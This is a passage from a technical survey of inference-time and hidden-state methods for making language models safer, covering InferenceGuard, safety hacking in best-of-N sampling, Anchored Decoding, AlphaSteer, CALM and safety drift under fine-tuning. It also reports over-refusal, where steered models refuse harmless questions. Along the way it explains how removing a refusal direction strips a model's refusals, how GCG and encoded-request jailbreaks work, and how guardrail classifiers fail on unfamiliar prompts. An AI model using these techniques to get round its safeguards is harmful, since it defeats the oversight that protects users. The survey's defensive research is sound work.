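SASA looks one token ahead. InferenceGuard, from Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, keeps a running account of the whole answer. Each answer starts with a safety budget, and a cost model, trained to recognise harmful text, charges for harmful content as it appears. If $z_t$ is the budget left at step $t$ and $c_t$ is the charge, then

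$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later charges count slightly less. Ignoring $\gamma$, an answer that starts with a budget of 10 and incurs charges of 3, 4 and 2 has 1 left, and another charge of 2 would put it over budget.

This turns text generation into a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of making choices step by step under a limit. The state is the text so far, each choice is a token, and the aim is the most helpful answer whose total charges stay within the budget. Ji and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state and assign an infinite penalty to any answer that uses it up, so the problem needs no separate limit.

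They prove that if the best policy for choosing tokens has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability 1. Otherwise, an over-budget answer would have positive probability, and its infinite penalty would make the expected cost infinite.

The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet. The prompt must have at least one answer within the budget, or no policy has a finite cost. Charges against the budget must never be negative, so that the remaining budget never grows. The hidden states and logits must contain everything about the text that affects its costs and what can follow, because InferenceGuard's theory represents the text by these vectors. The remaining assumptions are technical conditions on continuity. The biggest limitation is that the theorem concerns the best possible policy, and finding it would require comparing an astronomical number of texts.

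The program that Ji and colleagues tested uses a search instead:

1. The model writes 128 continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. A scoring rule ranks them by expected helpfulness and gives a large but finite penalty to any that has used up its budget or seems likely to.
3. If none passes, the model writes another batch and avoids tokens that it tried at the same positions in the failed one.
4. The search keeps the best 32 continuations and extends them in the same way. After the second batch, it goes on even if every continuation has failed.

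A critic network with 0.7 billion parameters reads the model's hidden states and estimates what seems likely. It learned from five sampled answers to each training prompt. The search can therefore return an over-budget answer even if a safe one exists.

The researchers tested InferenceGuard on Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and Beaver-7B, which does. The next table shows the share of answers within the budget, a reward model's average rating of helpfulness, and the seconds per answer. Best-of-N generates many complete answers and picks one, while ARGS scores each token during generation.

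| Method | Alpaca: within budget | Reward | Seconds | Beaver: within budget | Reward | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Best-of-N with budget | 65.7% | 7.78 | 145 | 97.8% | 9.01 | 58 |
| Beam search with budget | 61.8% | 8.69 | 82 | 97.4% | 10.31 | 39 |
| ARGS with cost model | 81.6% | 0.19 | 78 | 98.4% | 0.01 | 90 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

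With Alpaca, 9% of InferenceGuard's answers still exceeded the safety budget, which shows how far the search is from the ideal policy. InferenceGuard also takes more than 30 times as long per answer as either model alone. Safety needs to be read together with helpfulness, because an answer can be harmless but useless. Most of ARGS's answers were very short, and some were strings of unrelated phrases.

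The 100% for Beaver is weaker evidence of safety than it looks because the same cost model guided the search and graded the results. It shows that InferenceGuard can find answers the cost model scores as safe, but people or an independent classifier would have to judge whether they were safe. The test prompts were ordinary harmful questions, and Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work. The cost model also gives negative scores, averaging −2.94 for Beaver's InferenceGuard answers. If the program adds negative scores to the total unchanged, harmless text can restore budget that harmful text has used up, which the theory rules out.

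### Safety hacking

A search that compares more candidates is more likely to find a good answer, but also more likely to find one that the scorer wrongly accepts. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies this in a simple system that draws $N$ complete answers, removes those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest reward. The paper defines safety hacking as returning an answer that passes the filter but breaks the true safety rule.

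Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter, and earn a higher reward than any safe answer. This is plausible for a harmful request, because a reward model trained to value helpfulness may prefer an answer that gives the user what they asked for. The system returns an unsafe answer whenever the $N$ candidates include at least one of these, which has probability $1 - 0.99^N$:

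| Candidates drawn | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an unsafe answer | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% |

The general theorem does not need every unsafe answer to beat every safe one. Let $A(t)$ be the probability that a random answer is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above $t$, and let $B(t)$ be the same for unsafe answers. If the bar $t_N$ can rise with $N$ so that

$$N\,A(t_N) \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad N\,B(t_N) \to \infty,$$

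then the probability of safety hacking tends to 1. In other words, if the system draws enough candidates, some unsafe answers will clear a bar that almost no safe answer reaches. The filter's average accuracy doesn't prevent this. Wachi and colleagues construct cases where the average errors of both the filter and the reward model are as small as one likes, yet a large enough $N$ makes an unsafe result almost certain.

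The effect was milder with real models. The researchers drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 714 harmful or adversarial prompts, filtered them with Meta's Llama Guard 3, and judged their true safety with a separate classifier. When they ranked the accepted answers with the Beaver reward model, the share of unsafe results rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%. The candidates and filter were the same, so the difference came from how the two models ranked safe and unsafe answers.

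One remedy is therefore to choose a reward model that doesn't favour the filter's mistakes. A better filter also helps, since it lets fewer of them through. Wachi and colleagues also propose limiting how strongly the system concentrates on a few high-reward answers. Let $\kappa$ be the unsafe share of the accepted answers, and let $C$ measure this concentration, with $C = 1$ meaning that the system picks an accepted answer at random. They prove that the probability of an unsafe result is at most

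$$\kappa + \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

however many candidates the system draws. If $\kappa$ is 1% and $C$ is 2, the limit is about 11%. Their method, cPes, keeps $C$ low by drawing an answer at random, with a probability that grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a cut-off. It cannot remove the unsafe answers that the filter has already accepted, and with Skywork it did worse than simply taking the top answer (8.7% unsafe against 6.8%).

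InferenceGuard also generates many candidates, screens them with a learned cost model and prefers those with the highest reward. The theorems assume independent complete answers, so they don't cover its step-by-step search. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such searches may amplify a filter's errors more than sampling complete answers independently does, but they have not measured this. InferenceGuard's tests could not have detected safety hacking because they graded answers with the same cost model used in the search, so an unsafe answer wrongly scored as safe during the search would also have been scored as safe during grading.

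### Staying close to a trusted model

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different harm, the copying of copyrighted text from the training data, and needs no safety classifier. It combines a strong "risky" model, which may have memorised whole passages of novels, with a weaker "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The method follows the risky model as closely as it can while staying within a set distance of the safe one.

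The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a decoder with probabilities $p$ and a safe model with probabilities $q$, it is the average of $\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ over texts $y$ drawn from $p$. It is zero if $p$ and $q$ are equal, and large if the decoder often produces texts that are very unlikely under the safe model.

Since token probabilities multiply, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum:

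$$\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = \sum_{t} \ln\frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $y_t$. Averaging both sides over texts drawn from $p$ turns each term on the right into the expected divergence $D_t$ between the two next-token distributions at that step:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}[D_t] \le \sum_t k_t \le K$$

The first inequality holds if the decoder keeps $D_t$ within a budget $k_t$ at every step, and the second holds if these budgets sum to at most $K$. The per-token limits therefore limit the whole text, for every prompt.

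At each step, the closest distribution to the risky model's within the budget is a weighted geometric mean of the two:

$$p_t \propto q_t^{\,\lambda/(1+\lambda)}\; r_t^{\,1/(1+\lambda)}$$

Here $r_t$ is the risky model's distribution, and a quick numerical search finds the weight $\lambda$. If the risky model is already within the budget, $\lambda$ is zero and the decoder uses that model's distribution unchanged. Suppose the next word of a memorised passage has a probability of 99% in the risky model and 1% in the safe one. With a budget of 0.5 for the step, the decoder gives the word a probability of about 22%. Ten such words in a row would appear with a probability of about three in ten million, compared with 90% for the risky model alone.

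A fixed budget per token goes partly unused on steps where the models agree, so Anchored Decoding carries the unused budget forward. After nine tokens that use none of it, the tenth can use up to 5, and letting the memorised word through unchanged takes only 4.5. To guard against this, the method reduces the starting budget if the prompt itself looks memorised, based on the five prompt tokens whose probability under the risky model most exceeds their probability under the safe one. The reduction has the most effect early in an answer, which is when copying tends to begin.

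He et al. tested copying on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and factual accuracy on short biographies. With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model, they compared methods at settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the two models. Search results supported 53% of the claims made under Anchored Decoding, compared with 44% for TokenSwap, the best competing method, and 9% for the safe model alone. An automatic judge rated the fluency of Anchored Decoding at 4.02 out of 5, compared with 3.77 for TokenSwap and 3.0 for the safe model. Because the safe model is small, Anchored Decoding took only about 1.1 times as long to run as the 70B model alone.

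A limit on the average divergence still allows some copying. Suppose the safe model gives each token of a 200-token passage a probability of 1 in 20, and the total budget is 100. The inequality for $K$ alone would let the decoder reproduce the whole passage about 17% of the time if it otherwise behaved like the safe model. The limits on each step make this far less likely in practice. He et al. also give a version that bounds the largest log-ratio for any text instead of the average. With the same budget, the passage's probability would be at most $e^{100}$ times the safe model's, which is still negligible. This version produced more fluent text at a given level of protection but made more factual errors.

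The guarantee is an example of near access-freeness, which Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) define in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can have this property and still let a user copy training data word for word. The limit applies to each answer, so a user can extract a little of a text with each of many prompts. A single prompt that describes a work's ideas, without any of its wording, can also be enough to produce a copy. The proofs use models built to fail in this way, and Cohen accepts that the property may give useful protection in many ordinary settings.

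He and colleagues suggest using the same mechanism to keep models within other safety policies. The mechanism suits copyright unusually well, because a model that has never seen a novel is very unlikely to reproduce it. It is less clear where to find a trusted model for preventing dangerous advice. A small model may know too little to give such advice, but it would also steer the larger model away from harmless expert knowledge.

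### Averages, budgets and unfamiliar text

LARA, a method from Chittepu and colleagues, offers a guarantee about the average safety cost of answers. It rates each answer by its reward minus $\lambda$ times its safety cost. To set $\lambda$, they sample answers to a small set of prompts and search for the value that brings the average cost down to a chosen limit. The search is easy because the average cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases. The guarantee applies to sampling complete answers. For token-by-token decoding, LARA is only a heuristic, because the exact calculation would have to cover every possible continuation.

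An average can hide serious failures. If 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 99, the average is zero. Ji and colleagues saw a milder form of this with fixed-$\lambda$ Best-of-N on Alpaca. Its average cost was −1.27, apparently safer than the −0.63 of InferenceGuard without its critic, but only 52% of its answers stayed within the budget, compared with 88%. A limit on each answer is therefore better when a single bad answer can do serious harm, though a limit on the average may be enough for mild rudeness.

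Both kinds of limit depend on the scorer, which may do badly on text unlike its training examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten models that classify text as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 85.3% of the full test set but only 33.8% of new prompts that did not come from public datasets. Two other models sometimes wrote harmful content, such as disinformation articles, instead of classifying the text they were given.

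If InferenceGuard's cost model makes such an error, a harmful answer can stay within the budget. LARA has the same weakness, and its $\lambda$ must also be chosen before the new prompts arrive. Chittepu and colleagues warn that this choice may be sensitive to differences between the calibration prompts and later ones. SASA's boundary is learned from online comments, so even ordinary chatbot answers differ somewhat from its training data.

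Anchored Decoding's inequality holds for unfamiliar prompts too, because it compares two sets of probabilities that the decoder can compute for any text. The protection it gives depends on how the safe model responds to the prompt. If a user pastes in a page of a novel and asks for a copy, even a safe model that was never trained on the book may repeat the page, in which case staying close to that model gives no protection.

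## Removing or protecting directions in the hidden state

Steering changes the hidden state, unlike a mask or a learned score. The simplest methods add one direction to it or remove one. Either can also harm responses to harmless requests, and a lot of later work tries to limit that damage.

### Estimating a direction, adding it and removing it

To estimate a direction for refusal, researchers give a model many harmful prompts and sort them by whether the model refused or complied. They record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, average each group, and subtract:

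$$r = \bar h_{\text{refused}} - \bar h_{\text{complied}}$$

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, calculate this difference of means at each layer from 720 harmful prompts. An operator can then add the direction with some strength $\lambda$, or project it out:

$$h' = h + \lambda r \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h - r\,\frac{r^\top h}{r^\top r}$$

Here $r^\top h$ is the dot product of $r$ and $h$. Suppose the hidden states of the refused prompts average (4, 2) and those of the others average (1, −2). The difference is $r = (3, 4)$, so $r^\top r = 25$. A new prompt has the hidden state (2, 1), whose dot product with $r$ is 10. Adding half of $r$ gives (3.5, 3). Projecting $r$ out subtracts 10/25 of $r$ and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to $r$.

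*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) showed that projecting a single direction out of the hidden state stops a model from refusing harmful requests, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Anyone who can edit an open model can therefore use the projection to remove its refusals, producing what is called an "abliterated" model. *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content* (Belo, Soares and Guimaraes, 2025) uses several of these models to test a defence.

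A defender can add the refusal direction instead, but adding it for every prompt makes the model refuse many harmless ones too. When Sheng and colleagues did this to Llama-3.1-8B, the model refused every prompt from seven kinds of jailbreak. But it also answered only 4% of the harmless questions in XSTest, compared with 92.4% without the added direction. These questions only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

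### What linear erasure guarantees

Projecting out a difference of means also makes the averages of the two groups equal. In the example, both move to (1.6, −1.2). Many methods for telling the groups apart then stop working.

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, calls this property linear guardedness. A linear predictor computes $b + Wh$ from the hidden state $h$, and a loss function penalises its errors. Linear guardedness means that, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the individual predictions' losses, as is the case for squared error and the loss used in logistic regression.

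The proof follows from that definition. Within each group, the average loss is at least the loss of the average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, the average prediction is the prediction at the group's average hidden state. All groups have the same average hidden state, so this prediction is the same for every group. Always making that prediction therefore does at least as well as predicting from the hidden state.

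An earlier method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects out the direction it uses, and repeats until new classifiers fail. This can remove many directions. LEACE needs no repetition, and it changes the hidden states as little as possible, in mean squared distance, among all affine maps that achieve linear guardedness. An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. For a yes-or-no concept, the LEACE formula simplifies to

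$$h' = h - r\,\frac{r^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the hidden states and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how they spread. As before, the correction is a multiple of $r$. The difference is that $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which hidden states vary a lot anyway.

Even with this guarantee, a simple threshold can still detect many harmful prompts. Suppose the only number left after erasure is 0 for every harmless prompt, 1 for three quarters of the harmful ones and −3 for the rest. Both groups average 0, so the theorem applies and a linear regression learns nothing. But a rule that flags everything above 0.5 catches three quarters of the harmful prompts with no false alarms. The theorem doesn't exclude this rule, because it covers only convex losses and counting mistakes is not a convex loss. *Erasing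 the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, a common measure of how often a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one. In the example above, a non-linear rule that flags anything other than 0 catches all the harmful prompts.

Equal overall averages can also hide differences within a topic. Harmful medical prompts might score high and harmful financial prompts low, so that they cancel out. The theorem covers only the distribution on which the method equalized the averages, so a new kind of prompt can have a different average.

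In a language model, the most important use of a hidden state is as input to the rest of the model. The attention and feed-forward blocks there are non-linear, so they may still use information that a linear eraser leaves behind.

### Erasure against non-linear readers

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that non-linear probes readily recover concepts after linear erasure. To stop them, the whole distributions of the two groups must match, not just their averages.

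LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), learns a projection that brings the distributions together. The fewer dimensions it kept, the harder the concept was to recover, and in some settings probe accuracy fell nearly to chance. Keeping fewer dimensions also leaves less room for other information. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) traces this trade-off between erasing a concept and keeping useful information. The trade-off was milder for more capable language models, whose representations separate concepts more.

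A concept may remain in the hidden state even when a probe fails to find it, because a better probe might succeed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* raises this objection against earlier non-linear methods and offers an erasure method with a proof. But the proof relies on conditions about the full population of hidden states, which nobody can fully check from a sample. One of the paper's main tests removes gender from representations used to predict people's professions, a much simpler setting than a model in conversation.

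Even perfect erasure could be the wrong goal for safety, because a model that cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones cannot refuse only the harmful ones. This is a reason to keep the information about harmfulness and use it to decide when to steer.

### AlphaSteer

AlphaSteer calculates a different push for each hidden state. Its aim is a push close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction $r$ for harmful ones. The rule is

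$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta h, \qquad \Delta = \tilde\Delta P$$

where $P$ and $\tilde\Delta$ are matrices that Sheng and colleagues calculate in advance for each steered layer:

1. They record the model's hidden states for about 14,000 harmless prompts and make each one a column of a matrix $H_b$.
2. They find the null space of $H_b$, which consists of all vectors at right angles to every column. $P$ is the projection onto this space.
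3. They do the same for 2,000 harmful prompts to get a matrix $H_m$, and choose $\tilde\Delta$ to minimise

$$\lVert \tilde\Delta P H_m - R \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \tilde\Delta P\rVert^2$$

Every column of $R$ is a copy of $r$, so the first term is small when harmful prompts get a push close to $r$. The second term discourages large entries that would fit the sample too closely. This is a standard regression problem with an exact solution:

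$$\tilde\Delta = R H_m^\top P\,\bigl(P H_m H_m^\top P + \alpha P\bigr)^{+}$$

The symbol $+$ marks a pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. The preparation took 90 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B. Training the model to refuse took 20 minutes with the same amount of data and worked less well.

Harmless samples provably stay unchanged. Each column $h_b$ of $H_b$ is orthogonal to the null space, so $P h_b = 0$. Then $\Delta h_b = \tilde\Delta P h_b = 0$, and $h_b' = h_b$ for any strength $\lambda$. Since $P$ is linear, it also maps any weighted sum of these samples to zero, so the guarantee covers their entire span, including hidden states that nobody recorded.

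To find the null space, Sheng and colleagues use the matrix $H_b H_b^\top$, whose size does not depend on the number of prompts. For any vector $x$,

$$x^\top H_b H_b^\top x = \lVert H_b^\top x\rVert^2$$

which is zero only if $x$ is at right angles to every sample. The null space therefore consists of the eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^\top$ with eigenvalue zero. These are the directions in which the harmless samples have no extent at all.

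The table compares AlphaSteer with adding $r$ to every prompt. The attack column averages results over seven kinds of jailbreak, each applied to 100 harmful questions. AlpacaEval is a win rate on general instructions, and the unmodified model scores 50%. The last two columns show accuracy on 100 competition math problems and 100 school math problems.

| Model | Steering | Attacks refused | XSTest answered | AlpacaEval | MATH | GSM8K |
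|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 49.4% | 92.4% | 50.0% | 45% | 81% |
| | Always add $r$ | 100% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 37% | 65% |
| | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 48.1% | 46% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 20.6% | 97.2% | 50.0% | 67% | 96% |
| | Always add $r$ | 100% | 71.6% | 4.5% | 2% | 1% |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 48.1% | 65% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 24.7% | 82.0% | 50.0% | 44% | 79% |
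| | Always add $r$ | 99.4% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 48.5% | 43% | 79% |

AlphaSteer keeps most of the safety benefit with very little loss of performance on harmless prompts. CAST, an earlier and simpler method, adds $r$ only when a hidden state's similarity to those of known harmful prompts passes a threshold. In the same tests, CAST scored 0% on both sets of mathematics problems with all three models because it classified the problems as harmful.

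AlphaSteer's lowest score was Llama's 63% refusal rate on Cipher attacks, in which the attacker encodes the request. That figure depends on the grader. GPT-4o counted any reply that did not refuse as a successful attack, while Llama Guard 3 rated all the Cipher replies as safe, even those from the unmodified model. Sheng and colleagues consider Llama Guard mistaken. They illustrate the disagreement with a reply to a different encoded request, but that reply contains little more than advice to use strong passwords, so GPT-4o's grading may overstate the danger.

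The researchers also gave an attacker full access to the steered model and 200 steps of GCG, an algorithm that searches for token strings that break a model's refusals. The model refused 95.5% of the attacks with AlphaSteer, 79.5% when it always added $r$, and 57.5% without steering. The defense depends on choosing the right strength. Against a jailbreak that reverses the characters of a request, Llama refused 2% of attacks at $\lambda = 0.4$ and 99% at 0.5.

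### Harmless prompts outside the sample

The proof relies on a null space that, in practice, normally contains only the zero vector. Llama's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, and a sample of 14,000 will normally span all of them. $P$ is then zero and AlphaSteer does nothing. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the 60% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues as the null space. With this approximation, AlphaSteer can slightly shift the hidden states of even the sampled prompts.

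A three-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the first two coordinates of the harmless samples range from −5 to 5, but the third only from −0.1 to 0.1. The method treats the third direction as null, so $P$ keeps only the third coordinate. Let the third coordinate be 2 in every harmful sample, and let $r = (3, 4, 0)$. Ignoring the penalty on large entries, the fitted push is $\frac{h_3}{2}\,r$, where $h_3$ is the third coordinate. With $\lambda = 1$:

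| Prompt | Hidden state | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, in the sample | (4, 1, 0.1) | 5% of $r$ |
| Harmless, of a new kind | (3, 2, 1.6) | 80% of $r$ |
| Harmful, resembling the harmless sample | (2, 1, 0) | none |
| Harmful, on the opposite side | (2, 1, −2) | $r$ reversed, away from refusal |

A toxicology student's question might be like the second row, which the model may refuse even though it is harmless, because the sample contained nothing like it. The third row shows the corresponding safety risk, since protecting a region for harmless prompts also protects any harmful prompt that lands there. The last three rows would stay the same even if every harmless sample had a third coordinate of exactly zero.

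*PatchBench* (2026) likewise describes the push as vanishing for harmless prompts whose hidden states lie in the span of the samples. Real prompts can fall partly outside that span. Sheng and colleagues measured the share of each harmless test prompt's squared hidden-state length that lay in the directions $P$ removes, and found averages between 95.9% and 99.3%, depending on the layer. These shares are high, but because the measure squares lengths, a missing 4.1% corresponds to a component about a fifth as long as the hidden state.

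Coverage also depends on how much harmless text the operator collects. Llama answered 91.2% of the XSTest questions with 14,000 harmless prompts, but only 58% with 3,000. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same effect in models that also read images, though the loss was small.

Treating more directions as null makes the model safer but less useful. When Sheng and colleagues raised the share of null directions from 60% to 99%, Llama refused 98.8% of attacks, but its average score on the four usefulness tests fell from 67.3 to 42.1.

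However, a subject missing from the harmless sample does not always cause trouble. When the researchers removed all mathematics from the sample, coverage of mathematics prompts fell only from 97% to 92%. Accuracy fell by at most four points, from 95% to 91% for Qwen on school problems. Mathematics prompts evidently share most of their directions with other text.

An outside comparison was less favourable to AlphaSteer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) introduces a competing method that decides at each token how strongly to steer, and reports a better trade-off than AlphaSteer on three models, especially Qwen2.5-7B. The method also reduces each decision to one number, so an operator can see which tokens triggered the steering.

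### Removing toxic and harmful subspaces

Other defences remove several directions at once. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, do this to reduce abusive language. They let a model continue 2,000 provocative prompts and scored each continuation with a toxicity classifier. If deleting a token lowered the score enough, they labelled that token toxic. For each toxic token, they then calculated the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in which a small change to the last hidden state would raise that probability fastest. The few directions that best summarise these gradients span the toxic subspace. With $P$ now the projection onto it, the correction is

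$$h' = h - \beta P h$$

where $\beta$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete removal).

The mathematics of the last layer suggests that this correction works much like a soft ban on vocabulary. Apart from the final rescaling, the gradient for token $v$ is $w_v - \sum_u P(u)\,w_u$, where $w_v$ is the row for $v$ in the unembedding matrix and $P(u)$ is the model's probability for token $u$. The toxic subspace therefore consists largely of the rows for swear words, minus an average row. Removing it lowers the logits of those words and of others with similar rows. In one example, Mistral-7B completed "So, I'm starting to think she's full" with an obscenity before the correction and with a harmless remark about economic experts afterwards.

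The table shows the average toxicity of 20-token continuations, as rated by an automatic classifier, and perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text.

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.4% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 39.3% | 25.9% | 9.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-J-6B | 50.9% | 36.2% | 13.4 | 15.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54.3% | 53.9% | 30.0 | 30.2 |

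A proof shows that the method leaves hidden states at right angles to the toxic subspace unchanged. The proof is correct, but as with AlphaSteer, few real hidden states meet its condition exactly. The higher perplexity shows that the correction also affects ordinary text, although average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks barely changed. Applying the correction only when a classifier predicted toxicity worked better for Mistral-7B, with toxicity at 28.6% and perplexity at 8.6.

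Belo and colleagues' method, CALM, aims at harmful content more generally. It starts from 4,000 harmful prompts, each with one answer that complies and one that does not. A whitening step $W$ rescales the last hidden state so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally. A rotation $Q$ then lines up the main directions of the harmful and harmless answers with separate coordinates. CALM sets the harmful coordinates to zero with a matrix $D$ and reverses the other steps:

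$$h' = W^{-1}Q^{-1}DQW(h-\mu) + \mu$$

To evaluate CALM, the researchers measured how often a model assigned a lower perplexity to the harmful answer than to the harmless one. For the pretrained version of Llama 3 8B, which has had no safety training, removing 20 directions reduced this share from 77.9% to 44.7%, but it also doubled the perplexity of the harmless answers from 5.3 to 10.6. For the version with safety training, the best setting lowered the share only from 22.4% to 20.1%, and removing 20 directions raised it to 25.4%.

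CALM had a lower share than ProFS, an earlier method that edits a model by projection, on four of eight models and a higher share on the other four. On the pretrained Gemma 2, the share was 26.0% with ProFS and 52.1% with CALM. These figures reflect which of two given answers a model assigns the higher probability to, so they are only indirect evidence of what it would write.

### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

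CALM and the toxicity method would have no side effects if harmful behaviour used directions that nothing else used. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such directions in five open Llama and Qwen models and found none (*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025).

Most of their experiments concern weights. They took the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment training and identified its strongest directions. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the weight change that lay in those directions. The directions strengthened the effects of both kinds of training, whereas directions specific to safety should matter more for the harmful kind. For Qwen-2.5 1.5B, keeping the strongest quarter of the directions gave 53% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 50% for an equal number of random directions.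 Harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.80 compared with 1.65.

Another experiment mixed 20% harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the alignment directions from the resulting weight change. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together.

The researchers also compared the hidden states produced by mathematics prompts with those produced by two sets of harmful prompts, using 5,000 prompts from each set. They found the main directions in each set's hidden states and measured how much the subspaces spanned by those directions overlapped, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (one contains the other). All the subspaces overlapped more than chance would predict, but the two harmful ones did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics one.

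The experiment by Ponkshe and colleagues shows that harmful prompts do not have their own separate set of main directions. They conclude that safety is not linearly separable, but the overlap measure doesn't support such a strong claim about hidden states. Suppose the harmless states are (1, 5) and (1, −5) and the harmful ones are (−1, 5) and (−1, −5). Each pair spans the whole plane, so the overlap is 1, yet the sign of the first coordinate separates the two pairs.

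The researchers distinguish their result from steering. They accept that some directions strongly affect refusal in a given model at a given layer, and call this "local linear controllability". They dispute the further claim that these directions form a stable subspace that encodes only safety, which people could edit without affecting anything else. They tested only linear subspaces, so a curved region might still separate safe from unsafe states.

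This finding is a bigger problem for methods that delete directions than for AlphaSteer, because deleting a shared direction also removes whatever else the model uses it for. AlphaSteer only needs harmful prompts to have some component outside the main directions of harmless ones, and its results suggest that many do.

### Why fine-tuning can undo a projection

Operators often fine-tune a model for a particular job, and a projection fitted to the old model may not suit the new one. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, break the problem into two parts. A layer computes $y = f(Wh)$ from its weights $W$ and input $h$, where $f$ is a fixed function applied to each entry. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta W$ and the input by $\Delta h$, the output changes by approximately

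$$\Delta y \approx f'(Wh) \odot (W\,\Delta h + \Delta W\, h)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Either term alone can change the output, even if the other is zero.

Suppose a later part of the model responds to harmful content by computing $2h_1 + h_2$, and a safety layer sets $h_1$ to zero. For $h = (3, 1)$, this lowers the response from 7 to 1. If fine-tuning moves the hidden state to $(3, 6)$, the safety layer leaves $(0, 6)$ and the response is 6. If fine-tuning instead leaves the hidden state at $(3, 1)$ but changes the later computation to $2h_1 + 6h_2$, the response is again 6. In both cases, the safety layer still removes $h_1$, but most of the original response has returned.

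The two kinds of drift are linked, because the hidden state for a fixed prompt can change only if some earlier weights have changed. But if a defence protects only some of the weights, changes to the others can still move the hidden states.

Peng and colleagues' defence, CWAC, works during fine-tuning. It applies AlphaSteer's null-space calculation to weight changes, this time to protect the model's responses to harmful prompts that it already refuses. It also penalises changes in features linked to refusal, which a sparse autoencoder identifies. The researchers fine-tuned four models on three harmless tasks and then gave them harmful prompts. Averaged over the tasks, 42% to 66% of answers were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the model, compared with 10% to 24% with CWAC. When half of one task's training data was harmful, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 82% of the time after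 ordinary fine-tuning and 31% with CWAC.

These experiments measured a model's built-in refusals, so they don't show how quickly a run-time projection would fail. An operator could refit AlphaSteer after each round of fine-tuning, which takes only minutes. But estimating the refusal direction requires prompts that the model still refuses, and fine-tuning may leave few such prompts.

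## Keeping hidden states inside a learned safe region

Deleting a direction changes almost every hidden state, including those of harmless answers. Another approach is to learn the boundary of a safe set from examples and move only the states outside it. Projection onto a half-space does this when the boundary is flat. But harmful content comes in many kinds, and one flat boundary may not separate them all from harmless text.

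### A polytope of half-spaces

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, use many flat boundaries at once. Their method, SaP (short for Safety Polytope), treats a hidden state as safe if

$$\langle \phi_k, f\rangle \le \xi_k \quad \text{for every } k = 1, \dots, K$$

Here $f$ is a vector computed from the hidden state, and training sets each direction $\phi_k$ and threshold $\xi_k$. Each inequality defines a half-space, and the region where all of them hold is a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a cube. Adding half-spaces improved the defence until there were about 20 for one model and 30 for two others.

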